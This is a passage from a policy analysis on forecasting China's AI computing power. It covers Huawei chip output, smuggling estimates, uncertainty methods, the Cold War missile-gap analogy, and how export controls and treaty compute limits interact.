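
China caught up in a single jump when Huawei launched the 910A in 2019. Huawei then fell behind for four years. Another Chinese company, Biren, announced a chip in 2022 that was slightly faster than the H100, but never made it in large quantities. Huawei recovered slightly in 2024, partly because TSMC, a Taiwanese company, made many of the 910C's dies. A forecaster who extended this trend would have treated TSMC's manufacturing as evidence of China's progress.

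Blablová and Rahman also found that memory bandwidth was growing by 24% a year for Chinese chips and 13% for others. They wrote that if this continued, Chinese chips could catch up as soon as the next generation, but that controls on HBM might prevent it. The 950DT did reduce the bandwidth advantage of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from 2.5 times to 2 times. But Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, has 22 terabytes a second, 5.5 times as much as the 950DT. The 13% rate was an average over several generations of Western chips, so it did not predict a jump that large.

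Their overall judgement, that manufacturing and software would keep China at least one generation behind, has held up better than the trends. Nothing has contradicted it since.

### China in the AI 2027 forecast

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. Dean (2025) supplied the scenario's projections of computing power in *Compute Forecast*. He expected the world's computing power to grow 2.25-fold a year and China to keep using about 12% to 13% of it. His figures for China include foreign data centres that Chinese companies probably use, so they are comparable with ChinaTalk's total that includes rented chips.

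| Million H100e at the end of the year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, Dean's forecast | 18 | 40 | 100 |
| World, later estimate or projection | 20 | 48 | 118 |
| China, Dean's forecast at 13% | 2.3 | 5.2 | 13 |
| China, later estimate or projection | 2.8 | 4.2 | 5.9 to 7.6 |
| China's share, later estimate or projection | 14% | 9% | 5% to 6% |

The later figures for 2026 and 2027 assume that world sales grow 2.5-fold a year, and the range for China in 2027 covers both low and high levels of chip imports. Only the 2025 column compares Dean's forecast with an estimate of what had already happened.

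Dean's forecasts for 2025 were close. He put China's stock at 2.3 million H100e, between ChinaTalk's 2.8 million and the roughly 2 million implied by Epoch AI, which says its median of 660,000 smuggled H100e would be about a third of China's total. His world figure was only 10% too low, though he started too high and expected too little growth, and these errors partly cancelled out. He expected the stock to grow 2.1-fold from 8.5 million H100e. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that it tripled in 2025, which means it began the year at about 6.7 million.

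Dean's forecast of who would own China's compute was less accurate. He expected China's four largest internet companies to own 8% to 9% of the world's AI compute, or about 1.5 million H100e at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's count of chips that all Chinese customers bought officially is only about 1.1 million. Smuggled chips could account for the difference, but he expected most of those to go to other Chinese buyers.

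The assumption that China's share stays constant now looks wrong. To keep 13% of a world stock growing at Dean's rate, China would have to more than double its stock every year. Current projections have it growing by only half in 2026, because Huawei is short of memory and few H200s have arrived. By the end of 2027, Dean's forecast for China would be about twice the later projections, even though his world total would be too low.

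In *AI 2027*, China also begins to pool its chips in 2026. In AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins*, China has 15% of the world's compute, and a single national effort ends up with two-thirds of that, or 10% of the world's compute. At the end of 2026, 10% of world compute would be nearly 5 million H100e, more than China's projected total. The leaked DeepSeek transcript describes a far smaller allocation of 16,000 Huawei chips, or roughly 10,000 H100e.

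Some readers objected at the time that Dean had underestimated China. One complained, in a comment titled *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, that his section on chip production "basically completely ignores China". This is fair, since the section concentrates on TSMC and SK Hynix, but the omission hardly affected the world total because Huawei's 530,000 H100e in 2025 was about 4% of the computing power added worldwide that year. The omission matters more for China's total, which depends heavily on domestic chips.

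Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* says that its projections of world compute "draw heavily" on Dean's work, so if the two forecasts agree about the world total, that should count as little more than one piece of evidence.

### The missile gap

American intelligence agencies spent decades forecasting how many nuclear missiles the Soviet Union would build, and the government has since declassified many of their estimates. In August 1958, a National Intelligence Estimate, the agencies' joint judgement, concluded that the Soviet Union had the technology and industry to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and 500 in 1961 or 1962. Politicians warned of a "missile gap", and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in the 1960 presidential election.

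In June 1961 the agencies still put the Soviet force at 50 to 100 launchers. That September, after studying new satellite photographs, they reduced the estimate to 10 to 25. Historians now generally put the number at four. Soviet factories might have been able to build hundreds of missiles, but the first model was large, expensive and slow to prepare for launch, so Soviet leaders deployed only a few and waited for better ones.

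Forecasts then became too low. In October 1964 the agencies expected the Soviet Union to have 400 to 700 launchers by mid-1970, but it had about 1,300. In a 1974 article in *Foreign Policy*, the nuclear strategist Albert Wohlstetter compared 51 forecasts of Soviet missiles and bombers with what the Soviet Union deployed. American defence secretaries had presented these forecasts from 1962 onwards. The real number was above the middle of the forecast range in 49 cases and above the top in 42.

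Wohlstetter wanted to refute the common belief that American officials always exaggerated the Soviet threat and so drove an arms race. Critics, including the political scientist Michael Nacht, replied that his result depended on which forecasts he chose. His study begins in 1962, so it leaves out the missile gap. It counts launchers and bombers, which leaves out technologies such as missile defences, where American officials had expected more Soviet progress than occurred. The 51 forecasts were also not independent, because many of them concerned the same build-up in the late 1960s. Wohlstetter did show that officials could underestimate a rival year after year, which is enough to refute the belief he was attacking but not to establish that underestimates are the normal error.

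### From missiles to chips

The record on Chinese chips has the same selection problem. Anyone looking only at forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output would conclude that analysts underestimate China, while forecasts of chip speed and world share would suggest the opposite. Several of the low Huawei forecasts also repeated the same reported target and the same count for 2024, so they are not independent. With so few independent cases, forecasters have no good basis for a standard correction in either direction.

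People can also confuse capacity with output when they forecast AI computing power. The 1958 estimate described what Soviet industry could do, but people read it as a prediction of what Soviet leaders would do. Kessler's number was also an estimate of capacity, but output was higher because Huawei could use foreign dies and memory. A capacity estimate can therefore overstate output when a rival chooses not to use its capacity, and understate it when the rival has another source of supply.

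Chips are harder to count than missiles. Satellites settled the debate over the missile gap because launch sites were large and stayed in one place, and intelligence agencies could later watch new silos being dug well before they were ready. Satellites can find a data centre, but they can't identify the chips inside it or see chips in a warehouse. The number of launchers was also a reasonable first measure of a missile force, but an analyst can learn little from the number of chips without knowing which models they are. However, chip forecasts are quicker to check. IDC had a figure for Huawei's 2025 shipments within months of the end of the year.

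The largest difference from forecasting Soviet missiles, which the United States did not sell, is that China's stock of chips depends partly on American licences. An American forecaster therefore has to predict Washington's decisions as well as Beijing's. Grunewald's forecast of H200 imports for 2026 will probably prove more than five times too high, mainly because of political decisions that no one could have predicted by counting factories or wafers.

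## How should the uncertainty be calculated and stated?

Many of the forecasts that went wrong were single numbers, so readers couldn't tell how far off they might be. To publish a range instead, a forecaster has to work out how the errors in many inputs combine and how to handle possibilities the calculation leaves out.

### Monte Carlo simulation

The usual method is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats one calculation many times with randomly chosen inputs:

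1. The forecaster gives each input a distribution, which is a set of possible values with a probability for each.
2. A computer picks a value at random from each distribution.
3. It calculates the result with those values.
4. It repeats this thousands of times and sorts the results. The middle one is the median, and cutting off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% leaves the 90% range.

The smuggling estimate that Epoch AI scales up from reported cases makes a simple example. Its 90% ranges are 61% to 94% for the accuracy of the reports and 10% to 60% for the share of smuggling detected. Three made-up draws might look like this, with each total equal to reported diversion × share accurate ÷ share detected:

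| Reported diversion (H100e) | Share accurate | Share detected | Total smuggled (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 85% | 30% | 480,000 |
| 230,000 | 75% | 15% | 1,150,000 |
| 150,000 | 90% | 50% | 270,000 |

Dividing by a detection rate of 15% instead of 30% doubles the total, so the results extend much further above the median than below it.

Running more simulation draws makes the arithmetic more precise, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty in the underlying evidence. ChinaTalk ran 200,000 draws for smuggling in 2025 and got a median of 312,000 H100e, with a 90% range of 176,000 to 565,000. Running the simulation again would typically move the median by only about 300. But when the analyst raised the lower bound for smuggling because of the Supermicro case, the median rose by 30%, from 240,000 to 312,000.

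It isn't obvious how large such a revision should be. A new case adds to the known smuggling, but it may also show that investigators catch a larger share than analysts had assumed, which would lower the estimate of undetected smuggling.

### How errors combine

Suppose a result is the product of three inputs, and the 90% range for each runs from half to twice its central value. If the errors are independent and lognormal (so that an input is as likely to be twice too high as twice too low), the result's uncertainty is:

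√3 × ln 2 ≈ 1.20

e^1.20 ≈ 3.3

The result is uncertain by a factor of only about 3.3 either way, because a high value for one input often coincides with a low value for another. If the three errors always move together, nothing cancels and the factor is 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For a central estimate of 1 million chips, the difference is large:

| Relationship between the errors | Uncertainty either way | 90% range |
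|---|---|---|
| Independent | 3.3 times | 300,000 to 3.3 million |
| Correlation of 0.5 | 5.5 times | 180,000 to 5.5 million |
| Always move together | 8 times | 125,000 to 8 million |

Manufacturing yields probably move together. If CXMT's engineers learn more slowly than expected, yields of both its memory dies and its finished stacks will be lower. Sellers of smuggled chips also have good and bad years together because they face the same demand and enforcement. Epoch AI therefore gives all the sellers a shared random change in each draw, as well as individual ones. It also links the parts of 2025 before, during and after the US ban on H20 sales, because adding up independent draws "artificially narrows" the range of the total.

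A shared source can link errors too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains its estimates for five American AI developers, uses press reports of Anthropic's spending on compute in 2024 and 2025. It gives the two figures a correlation of 0.5, presumably because both come from the same news site. Other errors offset each other. When the US government blocks legal sales, smuggling tends to rise, so treating legal and smuggled imports as independent makes the range for total imports too wide.

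Errors also partly cancel when a forecaster adds up separate channels. If the errors in the four channels that ChinaTalk counted are independent, its range for China's stock should be roughly 2.2 to 4.0 million H100e instead of 1.8 to 4.8 million.

Averaging two methods can hide a disagreement between them. Epoch AI averaged two methods of estimating smuggling and published a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e. If a coin toss had decided which method each draw came from, the range would have been about 200,000 to 1.9 million. The wider range is easier to defend when nobody knows which method is wrong.

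### How growth errors compound

A stock that grows 1.5-fold a year reaches 3.4 times its original size after three years, and one that grows 2.5-fold reaches 15.6 times. The gap between the two projections is:

(2.5 ÷ 1.5)^3 ≈ 4.6

The gap is almost 13-fold after five years if the forecaster makes the same error every year. If each year's error is independent, fast and slow years partly cancel, and the gap after three years is only about 2.4-fold. Errors in compute forecasts are likely to persist, because a delayed factory or a new export ban affects several years in a row.

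Algorithmic efficiency is much more uncertain. Tadepalli's range is equivalent to a gain of 1.5 to 7.5 times a year, which compounds to between 3.5 and about 430 times over three years.

As a projection gets older, a new count can more easily improve on it. The table starts from ChinaTalk's range for China's stock, which is a factor of about 1.6 either way, and treats 1.5 to 2.5 as the 90% range for yearly growth:

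| Years since the count | Uncertainty of the projection either way |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.6 times |
| 1 | 1.7 times |
| 2 | 2.0 times |
| 3 | 2.5 times |
| 5 | 3.9 times |

A new count of the same quality as the original is more informative than any of these projections. Even a rough new count, uncertain by a factor of 2 either way, is better than a projection once about two years have passed since the original count. Without a new count, the projection is better than the old figure. If the stock grows at the middle of the assumed range, about 1.9-fold a year, it will be nearly four times the old figure after two years.

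### When the model itself may be wrong

A simulation can vary only the inputs it contains. However widely it varied China's HBM supply, it would not have predicted the Ascend 950PR, which doesn't use HBM. LogicFolding could make forecasts wrong in the same way after 2030, and so could a new route for importing chips.

If a figure has known alternative readings, the forecaster can have the simulation pick one of them in each draw. A single curve centred between two readings would give the most weight to a value that neither supports. OpenAI disclosed that it used 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity at the end of 2025, but not whether that covered only the computing equipment or the whole of each data centre, including cooling. Epoch AI assumes the equipment alone in 90% of draws and the whole site in the other 10%. China's official total needs similar treatment, because its value in H100e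 depends on which number format the government used.

AI speeding up AI research is harder to allow for, because it would make the growth rate rise instead of staying steady. Tadepalli models an "intelligence explosion" in which progress keeps accelerating with a fixed number of chips and human researchers. For this to happen, AI would have to take over research tasks quickly enough, and each doubling of cumulative research effort would have to more than double AI's efficiency at the tasks it can already do. The central estimate is that each doubling of effort multiplies efficiency by 2.1, only slightly more than required.

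The explosion occurs in 49% of Tadepalli's draws, but Tadepalli cautions that this is not the probability of an explosion, because the input distributions only cover the range of published evidence. A forecaster could instead publish one projection with steady progress and another with acceleration, and say what would have to be true for each.

Scenarios need clear labels because their ranges can look like 90% ranges. Epoch AI describes its forecast that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030 as "one scenario rather than a point estimate", and the true figure could easily fall outside that range.

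### Forecasts that depend on policy

A conditional forecast estimates what will happen if a government makes a particular decision. Forecasts of H200 imports should be conditional because the imports need approval from both Washington and Beijing. Nvidia assumed no licensed sales of that generation of chips to China in its latest revenue forecast, AsiaOne reports.

China is projected to have 8.1 million H100e by the end of 2028 if legal imports stop, and 11.3 million if all 3.4 million chips that companies applied to sell arrive. An official deciding whether to grant the licences needs to know the result of each choice. If the larger imports have a 25% chance, the weighted average is 8.9 million, which matches neither outcome and would be useless for that decision.

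In *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China*, Adamson, Khan and colleagues state the conditions their estimates depend on. They estimate America's lead in compute for a year with no US chip exports to China and no smuggling, and argue that selling China the B30A, a weakened Blackwell chip, would shrink that lead dramatically. They add that if chipmakers could not expand supply, sales to China would leave fewer chips for everyone else.

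Changing the policy assumed in a forecast usually means changing other inputs too. Epoch AI put the most chips a smuggling vendor might sell at 12,000 a year, but raised that upper bound to 40,000 a year for the months when the US had stopped H20 sales. A forecast that assumes large legal imports should therefore probably assume less smuggling.

### Concealment and exaggeration

Random errors tend to cancel, but a rival that hides chips or exaggerates its output biases the evidence in one direction. If every source misses half of Huawei's chips, a simulation with 200,000 draws will give a precise estimate that is half the true number.

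Huawei has reasons to do both. According to Epoch AI, it hid a foreign supply of logic dies by buying roughly $500 million of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. It could be doing something similar with the HBM whose source, Downing reports, it has not named.

Huawei's claims can make its products look better than they are. It reported that LogicFolding cut a phone chip's power use by 41% and raised its peak clock speed by 13%. Epoch AI found that Huawei had measured the power saving with the chip slowed down and the speed gain at a higher voltage, so a user can't get both at once. Because Huawei may hide its suppliers while overstating its chips' performance, a single correction for "Chinese bias" would make some estimates worse.

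A forecaster who knows the direction of a bias should shift the central estimate to correct for it. If the direction is unclear, it is better to widen the range. For example, OpenAI told investors in a memo that its competitor Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI, unsure which way the figure was biased, used a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts. It then compared the memo with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference between the two ratios.

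Evidence that the rival does not control is the best protection against deception. Huawei has much less control over what a laboratory finds inside one of its chips, or what Malaysia's customs office records, than over its own announcements.

### Making a forecast easy to check

Readers can test a forecast if they can see its inputs and run its code. Epoch AI publishes both, with a table of each input's distribution and the reasoning behind it. It also estimates OpenAI's compute in two ways, from electrical power and from spending. For the end of 2025, the power method gives 1.74 million H100e and the spending method gives 1.64 million. For the end of 2024, they give 384,000 and 506,000, so the close agreement in 2025 may be partly luck.

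Comparing a model with a known figure is a stronger test than comparing it with other estimates. Epoch AI checks its model of Nvidia's sales against the company's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100's generation) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025. Forecasters of Huawei's output have mostly had to compare their numbers with other outsiders' estimates.

A sensitivity table shows which inputs matter most. This one changes a single input at a time in the projection that gives China 8.1 million H100e at the end of 2028:

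| Input | Low and high values | China's total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chip production, 2026–2028 | Half or twice the forecast | 5.8 or 12.7 |
| Legal imports, 2027–2028 | None or 3.4 million | 8.1 or 11.3 |
| Smuggling each year | 190,000 or 1.3 million | 7.5 or 10.5 |
| Chips retired each year | 20% or none | 7.2 or 9.1 |
| Rented capacity | None or 1.8 million | 7.1 or 8.9 |
| Chips inside China at the end of 2025 | 1.15 million or 3 million | 7.6 or 9.0 |

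Production matters most to the forecast, and estimates of it could realistically be off by a factor of two, since several forecasts of Huawei's 2025 output were only half the actual figure. The number of chips already in China matters least, even though its high estimate is 2.6 times its low one.

Changing one input at a time misses the effect of changing several together. Tadepalli instead calculates how much of the variance in a result would disappear if researchers knew one input exactly. Efficiency growth alone accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about an intelligence explosion, and the other five inputs together account for 24%. The remaining 31% comes from interactions between efficiency growth and the other inputs.

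Forecasts also need to be specific enough to score. A standard rule for 90% ranges, in which a lower score is better, is:

score = width of the range + 20 × distance by which the result falls outside it

Suppose one forecaster predicts that Huawei will ship 1.2 to 1.8 million AI chips in 2026, and another predicts 0.8 to 2.5 million. Each forecast's score is the width of its range in millions, plus a penalty if the actual count falls outside it, so lower scores are better. If IDC counts 1.6 million, the forecasts score 0.6 and 1.7. If it counts 1.9 million, the narrower forecast scores 2.6 and the wider one still scores 1.7. This method works for shipments because IDC publishes a count, but not for China's total compute, for which no one may ever publish a reliable figure.

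### What to watch

The most useful indicators change before the chips reach data centres:

| Indicator | What it would change | Likely warning time |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing's approval of the H200s held in Hong Kong | Legal imports, by up to 600,000 H100e | Weeks to months |
| US licences for data centres that serve Chinese companies | Rented capacity, by up to about 1 million H100e | Months, with a deadline in February 2027 |
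| Monthly revenue of CoAsia and Faraday | Smuggled HBM | Months |
| CXMT's production of HBM wafers | Huawei's output | About five months |
| Orders for machines that bond layers of chips | Stacked Ascend chips, due in 2030 | Years |

Decisions about the H200s and rented data centres could change the forecast soonest. CXMT's wafers matter more over several years, because Chinese production has the largest effect on the total. The distributors' revenue is harder to interpret now that HBM prices have risen sharply.

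Product announcements are weaker evidence. Peddie cautions that some of the figures Huawei gave when it brought forward its next training chip still need confirmation from a datasheet.

Orders for bonding machines are an early but noisy sign of progress on LogicFolding. Epoch AI reports that China's share of sales at Besi, a leading maker, rose from about 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the fourth quarter. Chinese memory companies use this kind of bonding too, so the orders may have little to do with Huawei. EV Group, which makes the machines that LogicFolding depends on most, is privately owned and publishes no financial results.

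## Which decisions need a projection, and when is a snapshot enough?

Officials planning for the next few months can usually rely on a recent count of a rival's chips. They need a projection when they decide whether to export chips, restrict factory equipment or sign an agreement, because those decisions affect the rival's compute for years.

### How long a count stays useful

A count stays useful until the stock has grown by more than the count's own margin of error. ChinaTalk's estimate of China's stock is uncertain by a factor of about 1.6, and the projections above have that stock growing 1.5-fold in 2026:

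ln 1.6 ÷ ln 1.5 ≈ 1.2 years

Estimates of what the chips can do go out of date sooner. If the amount of work a fixed fleet can do at a given difficulty triples each year, it grows 1.6-fold in about five months. The release of a better open-weight model can make an estimate outdated in a day.

| Decision | How long its effects last | What officials need to estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing for cyberattacks in a crisis | Weeks or months | Working chips inside the rival's territory and the best model they can run |
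| Giving defenders early access to a new model | Months | How far the rival's models lag today |
| Licensing chip exports | As long as the chips stay in service | The rival's stock with and without the exports |
| Restricting factory equipment | As long as the machines would have run | The rival's chip output with and without the restriction |
| Limiting compute in an agreement | Until the parties revise the limit | The compute a dangerous model will need each year |

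### Why fixed limits in agreements weaken

Many proposals for an international agreement on AI would limit training compute, the number of operations used to train a model. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals. The four that give figures would ban training above limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. By Epoch AI's estimates, the lowest limit would have ruled out Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, and the highest would have allowed Grok 4.

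Any such limit weakens over time, because the same number of operations trains a better model each year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024, and inspectors who watched only clusters of 10,000 chips would miss the 2024 training run.

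How long a limit works depends on its safety margin and on the rate of progress:

years until the limit fails = ln(compute a dangerous model needs now ÷ limit) ÷ ln(yearly gain)

Suppose negotiators set the limit at a tenth of the compute that a dangerous model needs today:

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Years until the limit fails |
|---|---|
| 1.57 times (Patel and Han's small retrained models) | 5.1 |
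| 3 times | 2.1 |
| 10 times (Anson Ho's best guess) | 1.0 |
| 60 times | 0.6 |

To offset three years of efficiency gains, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to fall to about 4 × 10²³ if efficiency triples each year, but to 10²² if it grows tenfold each year. The tenfold rate is the top of the range that Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, takes from the literature. Revising limits on the basis of new measurements would therefore be safer than agreeing on a schedule of cuts in advance. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that treaty proposals call for periodic revision of their limits.

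As the limit falls, inspectors have to watch smaller sites. One proposal in *How to Catch a GPU* would regulate clusters as small as 16 H100s. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after three years the same cluster could train an equally good model in about ten weeks.

A state that wanted to cheat could also split a large training run across sites. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s spread over 20 data centres, and argue that a government could easily afford this even if it cost 30% more. They recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for hidden data centres. Tracking requires a good initial count, which nobody has for smuggled chips in China.

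Developers can also improve a model without a large training run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists distillation, longer reasoning, and fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower task and typically takes less than 1% of pretraining compute. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. He concludes that governments should prevent the training of dangerous models, because a state could never prove that it had deleted every copy of one.

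Limits weaken less if governments care only about the strongest models at any given time. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most compute, so Scher and Thiergart suggest that watching those developers may be enough in that case.

### Enough compute, or more than a rival?

Disputes over chip exports to China also depend on whether the absolute amount of compute matters or the share. In April 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Jensen Huang whether selling chips to China would help it build a model like Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had kept from public release because of its hacking ability. Huang replied that Anthropic had trained the model on "fairly mundane capacity", which China had plenty of. He argued that China had already passed the threshold for the capabilities that worried Patel, and that with its abundant electricity it could make up for weaker chips by connecting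 more of them.

ChinaTalk answers that chips differ too much in numerical precision, memory and networking for this to work. The more weak chips a developer connects, the more time the chips spend exchanging data, until extra chips add almost nothing. In its view, total compute matters for spreading AI through an economy, while the quality and concentration of the best chips determine who has the most powerful model. Huang's evidence on quantity was also weak. He said Huawei had shipped "millions" of chips in its latest year, but IDC counted about 812,000 for 2025.

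Patel objected that timing and numbers matter even if China can train such a model. If American companies train one first, they have time to repair the flaws it finds, and a million AI hackers are more dangerous than a thousand. Huang agreed that the United States should be first and have more compute, and he repeated this to the Senate in December, in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026). But he denied that this required keeping Nvidia out of China.

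Later evidence supports both men in part. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Mythos 5 on three simulated networks, so a Chinese company did have access to enough compute to reach that level. But it did so four to five months later, which is the kind of delay Patel wanted. Whether China has "enough" compute depends on the use:

| Use | How compute matters |
|---|---|
| Training a model to a fixed level | Threshold, which falls each year |
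| Running a model for a few people | Threshold, set mostly by memory |
| Searching many programs for flaws | More chips allow more attempts |
| Using AI throughout an economy or army | More chips serve more people and machines |
| Having the strongest model | Depends on the rival's compute as well |

The argument that China already has enough compute makes sense for the first two uses but does not apply to the other three, so the economics blog Noahpinion is too harsh in calling it incoherent.

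American lawmakers have tried several ways to write the distinction into policy. In December 2025 John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, proposed capping China's total compute at 10% of America's, according to ChinaTalk. If the United States had 72% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of that year, the cap would have been 1.4 million, below the 1.8 million already inside China. But if American compute reaches 210 million H100e by the end of 2028, the cap will be 21 million, twice what China would have at home even on the path with large imports. The cap would therefore preserve America's lead without keeping China below any fixed threshold for long.

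Moolenaar's later bill, the SCALE Act, would instead cap exported chips at 110% of the quality of the best chip China can make at scale. If that chip is the Ascend 950, and the bill measures arithmetic speed, the limit is about 0.56 H100e. Once Huawei makes the 960DT in volume, the limit would rise to about 1.1 H100e, and Nvidia could sell the H200. Legislators voting on the bill would therefore need a forecast of Huawei's production to know which chips it would allow Nvidia to export.

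### Do export controls slow China or help Huawei?

Supporters of export controls argue that the controls slow the growth of China's stock of computing power. McGuire estimated in December 2025 that exporting 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make itself in a single year until 2028 or 2029. Exports can also reduce supply in the United States. The Institute for Progress calculated in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) that making 100,000 new H200s could delay about 75,000 of the faster B200s, because both use the same high-bandwidth memory. America would then lose 1.7 times as much computing power as China gained. This loss occurs only while memory makers cannot expand supply, and the institute found only weak evidence of harm from selling H200s that Nvidia already had in stock.

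The argument against export controls is that they speed up China's switch from American chips to its own. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that Huang warned restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. Huawei could spend the extra revenue on better chips, and developers would have more reason to write software for them. Huang told Patel that it would be a "horrible outcome" for the United States if DeepSeek released a model on Huawei's chips first. Patel replied that selling Teslas and iPhones in China had not stopped Chinese companies from building successful rivals.

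China's behavior supports Patel's reply. After the United States approved H200 sales, Chinese regulators kept most of the chips in Hong Kong to protect demand for domestic ones. McGuire had argued that China's earlier refusal to import H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, but China kept restricting H200s long after it had won permission to buy them. Huawei would probably have a partly protected market whatever the United States did.

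The two projections for 2028 show how much domestic production imports would have to displace for controls to backfire. The high-import projection adds 3.4 million H200s in 2027 and 2028, when Chinese factories are expected to make 3.9 million H100e. Ignoring retirements, blocking those imports would leave China with less computing power unless allowing them would have cut domestic production by at least 87%. A cut that large is hard to believe while Huawei cannot meet demand.

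The argument for substitution is stronger over a longer period. Sales to a protected market could pay for factories that open after 2028. If Chinese output reached 12 million H100e in 2030, the low end of Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, controls would need to have caused only 28% of that output for it to replace the 3.4 million blocked chips in a single year. Scher and Thiergart, who favour concentrating compute in fewer countries, list faster growth in China's chip supply as a possible downside of controls and say its extent is unclear.

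Restricting chipmaking equipment could limit China's ability to replace foreign chips with its own. ChinaTalk's *Notes on Jensen v Dwarkesh* argues that Chinese companies could not make even as many chips as they do now without foreign tools that the United States could control. If a government blocked sales of both chips and tools, Huawei would have customers but be less able to supply them, at least until Chinese toolmakers caught up.

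Several kinds of evidence could show which effect is larger:

| Evidence | If controls mainly slow China | If controls mainly speed up substitution |
|---|---|---|
| Huawei's orders | More than it can fill, with or without imports | Weak when Nvidia can sell, strong when it cannot |
| Investment in Chinese HBM | Much the same after a ban as before | Rises after a ban and slows when sales resume |
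| Tools in Chinese factories | Still mostly foreign | Increasingly Chinese |
| Software | Developers prefer Nvidia whenever they can get it | Developers stay with Huawei even when Nvidia is available |

The evidence on orders currently favours the first explanation, since Huawei is raising prices and has more demand than it can meet. The software evidence is mixed, because DeepSeek tuned V4.1-Flash for Huawei's chips but still seems to use Nvidia's for its most important training. Investment is the hardest to interpret, because Beijing would subsidise memory factories anyway.

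### Objections to relying on projections

Projections depend on the policies they help officials choose. McGuire writes that fear of competition from Huawei was one reason the Trump administration approved H200 sales, which would affect how many chips Huawei sold. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, expects Congress to pass the AI Overwatch Act and the MATCH Act by the end of the year. The first would block sales of Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The second would stop the Dutch company ASML from selling its immersion lithography machines to China. Either law could make a projection from November obsolete.

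Conditional forecasts, one for each policy that governments might adopt, deal with this problem, though events will test only the forecast for the policy they do adopt. A snapshot does not avoid the problem, because an official who bases a long-term decision on one assumes that neither side's policy will change anything.

Worst-case forecasts can also feed an arms race. Barnett warns that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind its rivals, and that states expecting a ban may stockpile chips. Governments may also accept more danger for the sake of speed. US defence secretary Pete Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, contrast the memo with a law that requires the department to weigh delays against security. An alarming compute forecast would strengthen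 the case for putting speed first, though the memo is not evidence that forecasts cause such decisions.

Keeping forecasts secret would not prevent this, since politicians can raise an alarm without a forecast and people will guess if a rival is silent. It is better to publish the full range and say how likely the worst case is. Better evidence could also help. The American estimate of Soviet missiles fell sharply after satellites began to provide it, and the chip inspections that Scher and Thiergart describe could do the same for estimates of compute.

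Measures of compute also leave out talent, data and adoption. McGuire thinks China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and concludes that compute is the advantage America has to protect. Huang, by contrast, told Patel that most advances in AI come from better algorithms, so China's large number of researchers is its fundamental advantage.

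Patel answered that researchers need compute to test their ideas, and that the leaders of Chinese laboratories call it their main constraint. This is a good reason to forecast compute, but not to treat the result as a forecast of national strength. Tests of released models capture some of the effect of talent and data. Adoption needs a separate measure, such as the number of tokens an economy uses, because a state that uses a modest model widely may gain more than one that rarely uses a better model.

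### What governments must report

American law now requires a forward-looking assessment of adversaries' AI. Section 1535 of the annual defence act orders the Defense Department to create a committee on the future of AI. The section became law on 18 December 2025, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535 ("Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee")* (2025). The committee must assess where adversaries' AI is heading, "including any pursuit or development by such adversaries of artificial general intelligence", as DefenseScoop (2025) quotes the bill. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that matches people at most intellectual work.

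The committee's report to Congress is due by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues worry that the committee could become a formality, because it has no staff or budget of its own and has to meet only once every three months. By the end of June 2026 they had found no public sign that it existed, though the law did not require the department to announce it.

Published official judgements are less precise. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) reports that the US intelligence agencies' March 2026 annual threat assessment calls China "the most capable competitor" in AI. CAISI's tests of Chinese models are much more detailed.

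Some licensing decisions already depend on forecasts that have no official method. Under a January 2026 rule, companies that want to export H200s must certify that the sales will not reduce supplies to American customers, but the Institute for Progress points out that the rule does not explain how to determine this. Officials also lack a count of how many chips have been diverted in the past. McGuire writes that Huang could not or would not tell senators how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, the Singaporean company suspected of sending them on to China.

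Two amendments proposed in the House of Representatives in June 2026 would require more. One, published by the House Rules Committee (2026), would create a group of analysts to write classified assessments of adversaries' military AI at least once a year. The other, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Moylan, 2026), would require the Commerce Department to report to Congress every year on China's total AI compute and on the five Chinese organisations with the most.

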